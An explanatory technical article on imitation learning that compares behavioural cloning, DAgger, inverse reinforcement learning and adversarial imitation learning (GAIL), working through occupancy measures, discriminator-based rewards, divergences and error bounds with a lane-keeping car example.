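# Adversarial imitation learning and behavioural cloning: when learning from demonstrations needs a discriminator

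## Learning from demonstrations: the three approaches and what each needs

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. For example, a human might drive a car for a few hours while a computer records the camera image and the steering wheel angle many times a second. Engineers want to use these recordings to produce a program that steers the car and keeps it in its lane.

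The *state* is the situation when a decision is made, here the camera image. The *action* is the steering angle. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps a state to a distribution over actions. One drive is an *episode*, and the *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in it. At ten decisions a second, a five-minute drive has a horizon of 3,000. The *expert* here is the driver, but it can also be a slow but accurate planning program. A *reward* is a number attached to each step that measures how well the task is going. *Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward.

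Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the usual reasons for learning from demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward: good rewards are hard to design, and trial and error can be unsafe. For example, a penalty for distance from the lane's centre looks adequate until the car has to swerve around a cyclist, a manoeuvre the driver's log already contains.

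There are three main ways to learn from a log of human driving. Behavioural cloning (BC) trains a policy to copy the driver's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain those actions. Adversarial imitation learning (AIL) trains the policy against a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's driving from the human's.

### Behavioural cloning and the drift problem

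BC is ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. The engineer cuts the drives into M separate pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, ignores their order, and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to what the driver actually did. A probability of 0.8 contributes −0.22 and a probability of 0.1 contributes −2.30, so the pairs on which the policy is far from the driver weigh most. (For a network that outputs a single steering angle, engineers usually minimise the squared error instead, which amounts to the same objective under Gaussian noise of fixed width.)

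This sum doesn't depend on what happens after the car acts. Every $s_i$ and $a_i$ is already in the log, so computing the sum doesn't require a simulator, a test track or further help from the driver.

But the states in the sum are the ones the *driver* reached, while on the road the car meets the states its own steering leads to. If a small error on a bend leaves the car thirty centimetres to the right of where the driver would have been, the image from there looks slightly unlike anything in the log. The network's output is then slightly less reliable, so the next error is more likely and probably larger. The difference between the states in the demonstrations and the states the learner meets is called *covariate shift*, and the resulting growth in lost performance is called *compounding error*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction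 to No-Regret Online Learning*, attribute this to the violation of a usual assumption in statistical learning theory, that examples are independent draws from one distribution. Here, the learner's predictions change its later inputs.

The first mistake can have many causes, including too small a network, too few drives, a noisy sensor, a gust of wind, or a driver who overshot a few turns. Santana lists most of these, and engineering can't remove them all. So a low error on held-out pairs from the log is weak evidence that the car will stay on the road. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) draw this lesson in *Physical AI* from robomimic, a comparison of six algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks, in which low validation loss did not guarantee success.

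Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University anticipated the problem in the 1980s, while building a network to steer a modified Chevy van. In *ALVINN* (1988), he reported training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with its correct turn, rather than on human driving. It then drove a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. He hoped to train later versions on a human driver, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

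Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes the human-trained version. A person drove at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the network trained on the current image and steering direction. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the raw data contained no examples of steering back to it. Pomerleau's software created them by shifting each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and adjusting the steering direction to match each shift. Each original example became fifteen, fourteen of which showed the van out of position.

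He also worried that a long straight stretch would give the network too many near-identical images and erase what it had learned about curves. So he kept a pool of 200 scenes, and each time he added fifteen new ones, he removed the ten that the network handled best and five others at random. The van later drove at up to 20 miles per hour, its mechanical limit, including on parts of the road the network had not trained on.

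Pomerleau's fix needs a way to work out the right action in a state that nobody visited, but it doesn't need a classifier or any practice by the learner. For a van on a road, the right action can be worked out from geometry. This is much harder to do for a robot gripper that has half-dropped a cup.

### Counting visits: the occupancy measure

The *occupancy measure* of a policy describes this drift precisely. It records how often, on average over whole episodes, the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

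$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses the same idea in a version for endless episodes that gives later steps less weight.

Shrink the driving task to three states (centre, edge and verge) and ten decisions, with the car starting in the centre. The action "hold" keeps the car where it is. "Drift" moves it one place outwards, and "correct" moves it one place back. The expert always holds, and so never leaves the centre. The clone holds with probability 0.9 and drifts with probability 0.1, wherever it is. It never corrects, because the log contains no corrections to copy. A car that reaches the verge therefore stays there. The expected counts per episode are:

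| State and action | Expert | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, hold | 10 | 5.86 |
| Centre, drift | 0 | 0.65 |
| Edge, hold | 0 | 2.38 |
| Edge, drift | 0 | 0.26 |
| Verge, either action | 0 | 0.85 |

The expert visits only the centre, where the clone agrees with it nine times in ten. Yet the clone makes about 3.5 of its ten decisions outside the centre. In an episode of 100 decisions, with the same 0.1 chance of disagreeing in the centre, it makes about 90 outside. If each decision made in the centre earns one point, the *imitation gap* (the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's) is about 3.5 points over the short episode and 90 over the long one.

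Occupancy measures matter for imitation because a policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ times the reward for that pair. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected total under every reward defined on these pairs, including whatever reward the driver had in mind but never wrote down. Dividing each entry in the table by the total for its state also recovers the policy, at least for states the policy visits.

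An imitator could thus aim to match either the expert's actions in the expert's states, as BC does, or the whole table. The two aims coincide only when the fit is perfect. In the example it is imperfect, and the clone matches 90% of the expert's actions but only 59% of the expert's visits.

### Inferring a reward, or training against a classifier

IRL starts from what the driver was trying to achieve. In its classic form it is a loop:

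1. Start with a guess at the reward, say a weighted mix of lane position, smoothness and speed.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy that does well under that reward.
3. Compare the policy's drives with the human's, and change the reward so that the human's score higher.
4. Repeat until no policy clearly outscores the human, then train a final policy on the reward that results.

The reward applies to whole drives. If a policy cuts a corner and ends up on the verge, it receives less reward for the rest of the drive, and reinforcement learning attributes that loss to cutting the corner. Ho and Ermon conclude that compounding error is not an issue for IRL. That may be slightly too strong, since a badly inferred reward can still produce bad driving, but training does expose the policy to the consequences of its own mistakes.

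A drawback of IRL is that each change of reward creates a new reinforcement-learning problem. *Environment interaction* means the learner's own practice, in the world or in a simulator, without reward labels or the expert's help. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis on learning from fixed data, lists the need for this practice as a difference between IRL and BC. An accurate model of the environment can sometimes replace it. Ho and Ermon mention an IRL algorithm by Brian Ziebart and colleagues whose inner loop runs a form of value iteration, a planning calculation on a known model.

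AIL trains a policy to match the driver's behaviour directly, without trying to explain it. The current policy drives for a while in a simulator. Engineers then train a *discriminator*, D(s,a), a classifier that outputs the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round; Santana notes that most modern implementations put the expert at 1.) Pairs with a high D receive a high reward, reinforcement learning improves the policy a little on that reward, and the cycle repeats with fresh driving. The best-known algorithm of this kind is Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. If the best possible discriminator can do no better than guess, the policy's occupancy measure matches the expert's.

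In the three-state example, the expert's log contains no visits to the edge, so a trained discriminator gives every state-action pair there a low score. "Hold" at the edge therefore earns less reward, and so does the drift that led there, because reinforcement learning counts later rewards as well as immediate ones. If the policy tries "correct" at the edge, it returns to high-scoring states, and training reinforces that action. BC cannot learn the action from the same log because no demonstration contains it.

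The discovery takes trial and error, possibly a lot of it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, point out that reinforcement learning without a model of the environment often needs too many interactions to be practical on robots. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed but not the amount of practice.

### DAgger: practice with the expert present

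People often confuse AIL with DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), because both alternate between letting the learner act and retraining it. The method comes from Ross and colleagues:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the log by BC.
2. That policy drives, and the computer records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action she would have taken there.
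4. Engineers add the new pairs to all the old ones and retrain by supervised learning.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best on validation.

Step 3 of DAgger is an *expert query*. In the three-state example, the first clone drifts to the edge, the expert labels that state with the action "correct", and the next policy has an example of recovery to copy. Pomerleau made similar examples by shifting images rather than querying an expert.

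The expert can optionally take control for a fraction of the steps in early rounds, because early policies make many mistakes and can fill the dataset with states that later policies will never reach. However, Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, in which the expert has control only in the first round, often worked best.

DAgger uses no discriminator, learned reward or reinforcement learning. It roughly reduces imitation to "supervised learning with interaction", a description that *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) passes on. In DAgger an expert supplies the right action, whereas the discriminator in AIL only scores the action taken, so the policy has to find a better one by exploring.

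How practical the queries are depends on the expert. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human expert on a kart-racing game and with a near-optimal planner on Super Mario Bros. A planner can label states indefinitely, but a person will tire of giving the correct steering angle for thousands of frames. Gao and colleagues describe variants that limit the demands on the expert's time: ThriftyDAgger queries the expert only in states that look unfamiliar or risky, and HG-DAgger lets the human decide when to take over. They also caution that DAgger's guarantees assume a policy that can achieve low error in the states it visits, which a finite dataset does not ensure.

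| Approach | Demonstrations | Environment interaction | Expert queries | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | Yes | None | None | A policy |
| IRL | Yes | Yes, or a model to plan with | None | A reward and, after reinforcement learning, a policy |
| AIL | Yes | Yes, in every round | None | A policy, plus the discriminator that scored its practice |
| DAgger | Yes, to start | Yes, in every round | Yes, in the states the learner reaches | A policy |

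Unlike BC, AIL has the learner practise in the environment and uses a discriminator to score that practice. If the AIL learner drives better than the clone, we cannot tell from that result alone whether the practice or the discriminator made the difference. Practice is possible without a discriminator, as in DAgger. Anyone choosing a method for the lane-keeping car therefore has two questions to settle. The first is whether the learner needs to practise in the environment at all, or whether a larger log (or Pomerleau's shifted images) would cover the states it will meet. If it does need to practise, the second is whether it needs a discriminator to score that practice, or whether an expert's corrections or a simple hand-written reward would be enough.

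## How a discriminator turns demonstrations into a training signal

Ho and Ermon derived GAIL, which scores practice with a classifier, from IRL. They asked what policy results from first inferring a reward from the demonstrations and then training on it, and they found an objective that leads to the same policy without the intermediate reward. Santana still teaches GAIL as one of three foundational methods of imitation learning, alongside BC and DAgger.

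### The expensive loop inside IRL

A log of human driving is compatible with many rewards. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, including the human's. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed, narrows the choice by preferring randomness: among the policies that match the driver's average behaviour, it picks the least predictable. The *causal entropy* $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ measures this randomness as the expected sum of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over an episode. The method looks for the reward r that solves

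$$\max_r \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r] - \max_\pi \big( \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \mathcal{H}(\pi) \big) \Big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ is the expected total reward of policy π, and $\pi_E$ is the expert. (Ho and Ermon write this with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) The inner maximum is the best score any policy can reach under r, with a bonus for randomness. The outer maximum looks for a reward under which the human comes as close as possible to that best score. Zero everywhere now does badly, because a policy that acts at random collects the largest possible bonus while the human scores nothing.

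The inner maximum is the reinforcement-learning problem that makes IRL computationally demanding. In *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, Arenz and Neumann (2020) describe how to update a reward that is a weighted sum of features such as smoothness and speed. The gradient for each weight is the human's average on that feature minus the average of the policy that is optimal under the current weights. If the human drives more smoothly than that policy, the weight on smoothness goes up. Arenz and Neumann consider finding the optimal policy at every update feasible only for simple problems, such as those with a small number of discrete states. For larger problems, engineers have to approximate the policy's average by reweighting samples from other policies.

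### Inferring a reward amounts to matching visits

A reward that can take any value at every state-action pair will easily overfit a finite log. Ho and Ermon therefore subtract a penalty $\psi(r)$, the *regulariser*, which makes some rewards more expensive than others. Expected total reward is the sum of occupancy times reward, so a single function covers both halves of the procedure:

$$L(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a) - \psi(r) - \mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

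For each reward, some policy makes L as small as possible. IRL chooses the reward for which this minimum is largest, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy that reaches it.

Ho and Ermon's key step is to swap the order, so that the policy minimises L against the worst reward for it. In general, swapping a maximum and a minimum changes the answer. It doesn't here, because L is concave in the reward and strictly convex in the occupancy measure, and because any mixture of two occupancy measures is again the occupancy measure of some policy. Both orders therefore arrive at the same saddle point. (The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, although the experiments use continuous ones.)

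After the swap, the maximum over rewards depends only on how far apart the two tables of visits are:

$$d_\psi(\rho_E, \rho_\pi) = \max_r \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a) - \psi(r).$$

IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces the policy that minimises $d_\psi(\rho_E, \rho_\pi) - \mathcal{H}(\pi)$. The regulariser $\psi$ determines how to measure the distance between the tables $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$, and the reward appears only in the calculation of that distance.

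When ψ is constant, there is no penalty. If the expert then visits some pair even slightly more often than the learner does, raising the reward at that pair can make the distance arbitrarily large. The distance is therefore finite only if the tables agree everywhere, so the procedure reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. The rewards are Lagrange multipliers for the constraints that each entry of the learner's table equal the expert's, and the loop in classic IRL searches for the right multipliers.

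But exact matching is useless with a real log. Five minutes of driving contain a few thousand camera images, which leave out nearly every image the car could see. The estimated occupancy of those missing images is zero, so an exact match would require the car never to see them. Exact matching would also impose one constraint for every state-action pair, which is far too many to solve for.

For most purposes, a policy only needs to match the expert's occupancy measure approximately. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, when the true reward depends only on the state and action, a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's also collects a similar long-term reward.

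### Apprenticeship learning: the same game with fewer rewards

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng (2004) and Umar Syed and Robert Schapire (2007) had already found ways to match approximately, under the name *apprenticeship learning*. Ho and Ermon showed that these methods solve the same kind of problem with a restricted set of rewards R:

$$\min_\pi \max_{r \in R} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r].$$

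This is a two-player game. One player picks the reward in R that makes the policy score furthest below the human, and the other changes the policy to reduce that gap. The regulariser for this game is zero inside R and infinite outside it.

In both methods, R consists of weighted sums of hand-chosen features. Abbeel and Ng require the squares of the weights to sum to at most one, which makes the worst gap the straight-line distance between the human's average features and the policy's. Syed and Schapire require non-negative weights that sum to one, so the worst gap is the policy's largest shortfall from the human on any one feature.

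A few averages are easy to estimate from a small log, and a simple formula gives the worst reward in R. Ho and colleagues had used this approach earlier in 2016, training large neural-network policies in environments with hundreds of observation dimensions.

Under this restriction, the reward can't reflect any difference that the features don't record. Suppose the only feature for lane position is the signed distance from the centre. A human who stays in the middle averages zero, and so does a car that swings fifty centimetres left and then the same distance right. Every reward in R gives the two the same score, so the game can end with a car that weaves. Adding the squared distance as a feature would fix this, but the designer has to think of it first. On a simulated four-legged robot in Ho and Ermon's benchmark, both feature-based methods did worse than random actions.

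### Letting a classifier set the reward

GAIL admits any reward that is positive everywhere, and uses the regulariser to make extreme values unprofitable. In terms of rewards, the GAIL regulariser is the expert's average of $r - \log(1 - e^{-r})$. Substituting it into the distance cancels the expert's plain r term and leaves

$$\max_r \sum_{s,a} \rho_E(s,a) \log\big(1 - e^{-r(s,a)}\big) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

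Raising the reward at a pair from 5 to 50 now adds less than 0.01 per visit by the expert and subtracts 45 per visit by the learner.

Next, write D for $1 - e^{-r}$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Then $r = -\log(1 - D)$, and the expression becomes

$$\max_D \sum_{s,a} \rho_E(s,a) \log D(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a) \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big).$$

This is the standard objective for training a classifier to tell two sets of examples apart. Finding the worst reward for the policy has turned into training a discriminator, and no designer has to supply the features. (Because Ho and Ermon reverse the labels, their formulas have D and 1 − D exchanged.)

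Dividing the visit counts by the horizon turns them into shares of time that add up to one. At each pair, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

If the expert spends 0.06 of its time on a pair and the learner spends 0.02, the discriminator's optimal output is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. This means that in an equal mix of expert and learner examples, three out of four occurrences of the pair would be the expert's. With four learner examples for every expert example, the optimal output for the same pair falls to 0.43.

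The discriminator's two probabilities also give the ratio of the shares, since 0.75/0.25 = 3. Arenz and Neumann point out that estimating this ratio is easier than estimating the two distributions separately, because the ratio can be computed from the distributions but not the other way around.

Putting $D^*$ back into the objective gives a measure of the distance between the tables. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum p \log (p/q)$, is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* uses it to compare both distributions with their average, $m = (\rho_E + \rho_\pi)/2$:

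$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, m).$$

The best discriminator's objective equals $2 D_{\mathrm{JS}} - \log 4$, where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policy's table and the expert's. The objective is −1.39 when the tables are identical and the discriminator can only guess, and 0 when they have no pair in common. A policy that minimises this objective therefore also minimises its divergence from the expert. Ho and Ermon leave out the factors of one half in the divergence, which *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) includes. *f-GAIL* (2020) notes the constant shift of log 4.

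The maximum-entropy principle was important for deriving GAIL, and the full objective includes an entropy bonus with an adjustable weight. In their experiments, Ho and Ermon set that weight to zero on every task except one.

This derivation does not by itself solve the problem of the missing camera images. A discriminator with unlimited capacity could memorise the log, giving 1 to each logged image and 0 to everything else. The best policy would again be one that reproduces the log exactly, although the penalty for failing would now be finite. In practice, D is a neural network of limited size, which tends to give similar scores to similar images, so the policy is rewarded when its images are close to the logged ones.

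That limitation also has a drawback. A discriminator trained from a restricted class gives only a lower bound on the true divergence, as Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) show in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*. If the network can't represent the difference between weaving and driving straight, GAIL can't detect it, just as apprenticeship learning can't.

### One round of training

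The method borrows its training scheme from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. An image generator can learn from the derivatives of the discriminator's output with respect to each pixel. But in imitation learning, the states a policy reaches also depend on the environment, which usually can't be differentiated, so the policy has to learn from the discriminator's score by reinforcement learning.

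In the three-state lane example, the clone spends 0.586 of its time on "hold" in the centre, and the expert spends all of its time there. Suppose the clone also has a tiny chance of trying "correct", too small to change these shares. One round then goes as follows:

1. **Roll out the policy.** The car drives a batch of episodes in the simulator, and the computer records every state-action pair.
2. **Update the discriminator.** A gradient step raises log D on pairs from the expert's log and log(1 − D) on pairs from the new batch. With enough such steps, D would reach 1/1.586 = 0.63 for "hold" in the centre and 0 for every other pair.
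3. **Turn the output into a reward.** The formula −log(1 − D) gives 1.00 for "hold" in the centre and 0 for everything else.
4. **Take a policy step.** The update follows the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$, where Q(s,a) is the total reward from that decision onwards. Actions with a high Q become more probable.

The training program then returns to step 1 with the new policy.

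Recovering from the edge is worthwhile because Q includes later rewards. With five decisions left, "correct" earns nothing itself, but it leads to four holds in the centre, which earn 4.00 in total. Holding at the edge for all five decisions earns nothing.

The reward changes in every round. As the car spends more time in the centre, the learner's share approaches the expert's, D falls towards 0.5, and the reward for "hold" drops from 1.00 to 0.69. The reward per decision can fall while the driving gets better, because it measures the difference between the expert and the current policy. Arenz and Neumann warn that the reward can quickly become invalid if the policy changes too greedily.

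A large policy update can overshoot. The high reward for the pair with D = 0.75 trains the learner to visit it more often. If one update raises the learner's share from 0.02 to 0.18, the learner visits the pair three times as often as the expert does, and D drops to 0.25. The next round pushes the policy back, possibly too far.

To prevent such swings, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy's action probabilities can change in one step. The convergence argument for GANs also assumes small generator updates, and it assumes that the discriminator is trained to its optimum in each round. Implementations usually meet only the first assumption, because a nearly perfect discriminator can leave the generator with almost no gradient.

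Arenz and Neumann propose an alternative in which the reward itself includes a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. They prove that even large updates then improve the policy, though they still assume an optimal discriminator.

### Three rewards from the same score

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, separate two jobs in each round: estimating the ratio of expert to learner visits, and converting that ratio into a reward. GAIL's derivation gives −log(1 − D), but programmers also use log D and the difference log D − log(1 − D), which is simply the logarithm of the ratio. The three formulas give quite different numbers for the same discriminator:

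| Expert's share | Learner's share | D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 1.39 | −0.29 | 1.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.29 | −1.39 | −1.10 |
| 0.0008 | 0.0792 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |

All three rewards rank the pairs in the same order. −log(1 − D) gives nearly the same reward to a pair the learner visits three times too often and one it visits ninety-nine times too often, while log D gives them very different rewards. As D approaches 1, −log(1 − D) grows without limit and log D flattens out at zero. The log ratio is sensitive at both ends. The rewards also differ in sign, which can bias the learner when episodes vary in length.

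Each formula corresponds to a divergence. Up to constants, the reward for a pair is the rate at which that divergence falls when the learner spends slightly more time on it.

- **−log(1 − D)** corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as in the derivation above.
- **log D − log(1 − D)** corresponds to the *reverse KL* divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E)$. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), a later method designed to recover a reusable reward, trains its policy on this formula.
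- **log D** belongs to what Chirra and colleagues list as an unnamed divergence. For image generation, *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) identifies it as approximately $\mathrm{KL}(\tfrac{1}{2}\rho_E + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E)$ and calls it the softened reverse KL, because it behaves much like the reverse KL.

Papers differ on which of these they call "the GAIL reward". *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) uses the name for log D and pairs it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Chirra and colleagues use it for −log(1 − D), the reward Ho and Ermon's algorithm gives once the labels are swapped. Readers comparing published results therefore need to check which formula each paper uses.

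All of these divergences would lead to the same answer if the policy could match the expert exactly, but they lead to different answers when it can't. Ke and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, imitated by a policy that can output only a single, fixed-width bell curve of steering angles.

The *forward KL* divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi)$, heavily penalises a policy for missing anything the expert does, so the best-fitting curve is centred between the two routes and the car hits the obstacle. The reverse KL penalises a policy for doing what the expert doesn't do, so the policy settles on one side. In Ke and colleagues' tests, the Jensen-Shannon divergence also led policies to steer between the routes. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead group it with the reverse KL as tending more towards a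 single route, but their experiments didn't settle whether that tendency helps.

The derivation also doesn't show that GAIL's reward is the best one for training. Chirra and colleagues had a language model write candidate reward formulas as code and combine the better ones. They scored each formula by how closely the trained policy's behaviour matched the expert's. They report that the best-scoring formula outperformed the standard ones on tasks not used in the search, although it has no convergence guarantee.

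### Where the learner goes and what it does there

BC fits into the same framework. Maximising the log-probability of the driver's actions is equivalent to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big],$$

a forward KL between the two action distributions, averaged over the expert's states. Nothing in this expression depends on how often the learner reaches those states. The discriminator's log ratio does depend on it, because occupancy is the share of time in a state multiplied by the probability of the action there:

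$$\log \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)} = \log \frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)} + \log \frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The earlier pair's shares of 0.06 and 0.02 could arise if the expert spends 10% of its time in the state and takes the action 60% of the time there, while the learner spends 4% of its time in the state and takes the action 50% of the time there. The log ratio of 1.10 then splits into 0.92 for the state and 0.18 for the action. BC would correct the small difference in how often they take the action. The learner also reaches the state less than half as often as it should, which accounts for most of the signal, but BC does not measure this.

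The state term depends on $\rho_\pi(s)$, which describes how often the learner visits each state. The expert's log doesn't contain this information, so GAIL has to run the learner in the environment in every round. Arenz and Neumann also describe an offline variant that estimates the learner's visits from recorded transitions instead. Without either the learner's runs or these estimates, a discriminator could compare only the two policies' actions in states the expert had visited, which is the comparison BC makes without a discriminator.

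## Proofs that matching visited states reduces compounding error

The clone in the three-state lane example lost about 3.5 points over ten decisions and 90 over a hundred, so its loss grew much faster than the episode length. Several proofs show how fast such losses can grow and when matching the states the expert visits slows that growth. Most assume that each step earns between 0 and 1 point, so the imitation gap cannot exceed the episode length, H.

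### One mistake in ten thousand steps

The classic bound for BC comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose the expert is *deterministic*, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. Let ε be the chance that the clone picks a different action, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then

$$\text{imitation gap} \le \min\{H,\; H^2 \varepsilon\}.$$

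One factor of H comes from the H steps at which the clone could make its first mistake. Until then, it is still in states the expert visits, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode is at most Hε. The other factor comes from the bound's assumption that the clone loses every remaining point after its first mistake.

For a clone that never recovers, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the expected loss as

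$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon (1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} (H - t + 1),$$

which is the chance that the first mistake happens at step t, multiplied by the number of steps left. With ε = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, the sum is 48.4 points out of 1,000. Only 9.5% of episodes contain a mistake, but a mistake costs about half an episode on average. (The bound gives 100, because it charges each mistake for the whole episode.) Doubling the horizon to 2,000 raises the loss to 187 points, nearly four times as much.

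If a mistake loses points only on the step where it happens, the same clone loses Hε = 0.1 points over 1,000 steps and 0.2 over 2,000. Its accuracy on held-out data from the log is 99.99% in both cases, so the nearly 500-fold difference comes entirely from what happens after a mistake.

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which a policy with error rate ε loses on the order of H²ε. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that BC would learn this example perfectly from a single demonstration. The example therefore left open whether BC has to lose this much when it learns from a given number of demonstrations, and whether another method could do better with the same data.

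### What N demonstrations can buy without practice

Rajaraman and colleagues answered both questions for problems with a finite number S of states and N complete demonstrations. The policy may use a different rule at each step, so the expert's action in a state at step 5 does not determine what to do in that state at step 6.

With a deterministic expert, BC can copy the action exactly wherever a demonstration has visited that state at that step. All its errors come from the states that are missing. If the expert visits a state with probability p at some step, all N demonstrations miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, so it adds at most $p(1-p)^N$ to the clone's error rate. Common states add little because the log almost always contains them, and very rare states add little because the clone almost never needs them. The worst are those with p near 1/N, and even they add only about 0.37/N each.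 Adding up S states gives an error rate of order S/N, and Ross and Bagnell's bound turns this into an imitation gap of order

$$\frac{S H^2}{N}.$$

Ignoring constants, behavioural cloning would need about ten million demonstrations to guarantee a gap below 1% of the maximum reward in a problem with 100 states and 1,000 steps.

No other offline method can give a better guarantee. To prove this, Rajaraman and colleagues built a family of problems with one bad state and S − 1 good ones. In a good state, the expert's action earns a point and draws the next good state at random. Every other action leads to the bad state, which has no exit and no reward. Most of the good states are rare, with probability 1/(N + 1) each, so any one of them is absent from the log at a given step about 37% of the time. A learner that reaches an absent state has no information about the right action or about where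 each action leads, so it can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it gets no reward for the rest of the episode.

The same lower bound applies even to a learner that can query the expert during N episodes of practice, as in DAgger. If the learner departs from the expert's advice, it falls into the bad state, where further queries are useless. It learns the most by following the expert throughout, which produces the same data that BC starts with. This worst case is rather harsh because the learner can't recover from a mistake. When a car can steer back to the centre of its lane, expert labels for what to do at the edge are useful.

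A later analysis of BC, based on log loss and different assumptions from those behind the quadratic term, narrows the gap between offline and interactive methods. The next section covers this analysis.

### Knowing where actions lead

The offline lower bound depends on the learner's ignorance of the environment. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore also considered a learner that has the same N demonstrations but knows the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after each action. An accurate simulator would supply roughly this. Their algorithm for it, MIMIC-MD, works as follows:

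1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Copy the expert's action wherever the first half contains it.
3. In the second half, find the demonstrations that pass through a state missing from the first half, and record how often they visit each state-action pair from then on.
4. Choose the remaining actions so that the policy's own visits after reaching a missing state, calculated from the known dynamics, match those frequencies as closely as possible.

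The log still lacks the expert's action in many states. But the learner can now calculate which choices there would lead back to the places the expert goes. For a deterministic expert, the gap falls to the order of

$$\min\left\{ H\sqrt{\frac{S}{N}},\; \frac{S H^{3/2}}{N} \right\}.$$

In the problem with 100 states and 1,000 steps, this reduces the requirement from ten million demonstrations to about 320,000.

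Step 2 is important for this result. Estimates of a whole distribution usually improve only with the square root of N, so a method that matches all visits also improves at that slow rate. MIMIC-MD matches only the visits that follow a missing state, and these become rarer as the log grows. Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that ordinary matching can't achieve the faster rate, because it may choose a different action from the expert's even in states where the log records what the expert did.

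In 2020 it was unclear whether a better algorithm could remove the remaining factor of √H. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, proved a lower bound of order $H^{3/2}/N$ for any number of states above two, so the growth with H in MIMIC-MD's faster rate is the best possible in general. They also showed that the algorithm can be run efficiently, even though its matching step involves products of up to H unknown probabilities.

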